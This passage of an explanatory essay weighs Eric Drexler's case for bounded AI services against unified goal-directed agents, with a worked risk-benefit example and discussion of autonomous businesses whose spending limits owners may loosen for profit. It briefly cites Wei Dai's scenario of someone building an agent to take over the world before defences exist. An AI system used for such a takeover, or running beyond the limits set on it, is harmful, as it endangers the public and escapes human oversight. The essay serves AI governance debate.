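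People would also have motives to build unified agents even if Drexler's argument were correct. Ngo thought researchers would be biased toward building a single agent with goals, even if another approach were equally good, because humans think of one another as agents with goals. Wei Dai suggested that someone might build a unified agent quickly to take over the world before anyone had prepared defences.

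Interest in autonomous businesses arose before there was evidence that they make money. Slashdot reports that Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening Pion, its platform for autonomous companies, to others. The businesses on Pion may have spending limits and rules, which would make them closer to services than to money-maximisers. But customers have a reason to loosen those limits if doing so brings in more profit.

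### Why a small difference still matters

Drexler's claim matters even if unified agents add some value, because it means people should judge them against bounded agentic services. If these services can provide most of the benefits a powerful unified agent might bring, such as curing diseases and speeding up science, only the additional benefits count in favour of the riskier agent.

An invented example shows how much this affects the decision. Suppose a unified agent would be worth $10 trillion to society, and that it adds a probability p of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. Compared with having no advanced AI, the agent is worth building as long as

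p < 10 / 100 = 10%.

Now suppose that bounded services could provide all but $1 billion of the same benefit without the added risk. The agent is then worth building only if

p < 0.001 / 100 = 0.001%,

or one chance in 100,000. The agent is the same in both cases, but a risk that might have seemed acceptable is now far too large.

This defence works only if unified agents add roughly as little value beyond services as Drexler expects. If a unified agent would cure cancer five years earlier than services would, people would have to weigh the lives saved in those years against the risk. Drexler doesn't think biomedical research presents that choice, because many systems can automate its separate parts under human oversight. He advises people to avoid the problem of giving a unified agent the right goals until someone has solved it.

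In 2023 Drexler put the burden of proof on advocates of powerful unified agents, saying he knew of "no persuasive argument for the superior value (or safety!)" of such systems. He thought the remaining reasons for building them were inertia, a habit of imagining AI in human form, and bragging rights, and that none of these could justify an increased risk to human existence. The money an agent could earn is a better argument, since it gives the owner a practical reason to want one, but it is a poor reason for society to accept the risk because much of the owner's gain may come at other people's expense.

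The defence is therefore more useful as an argument for governments and cautious companies than as a prediction. It gives them grounds to insist on bounded tasks without giving up the benefits of capable agents. It is less persuasive to an owner who keeps the profits while others bear most of the risk. Drexler expected the greatest danger from advanced AI to come from people acting irresponsibly, maliciously or in pursuit of power, and such people are unlikely to choose the safer system just because it is nearly as good.
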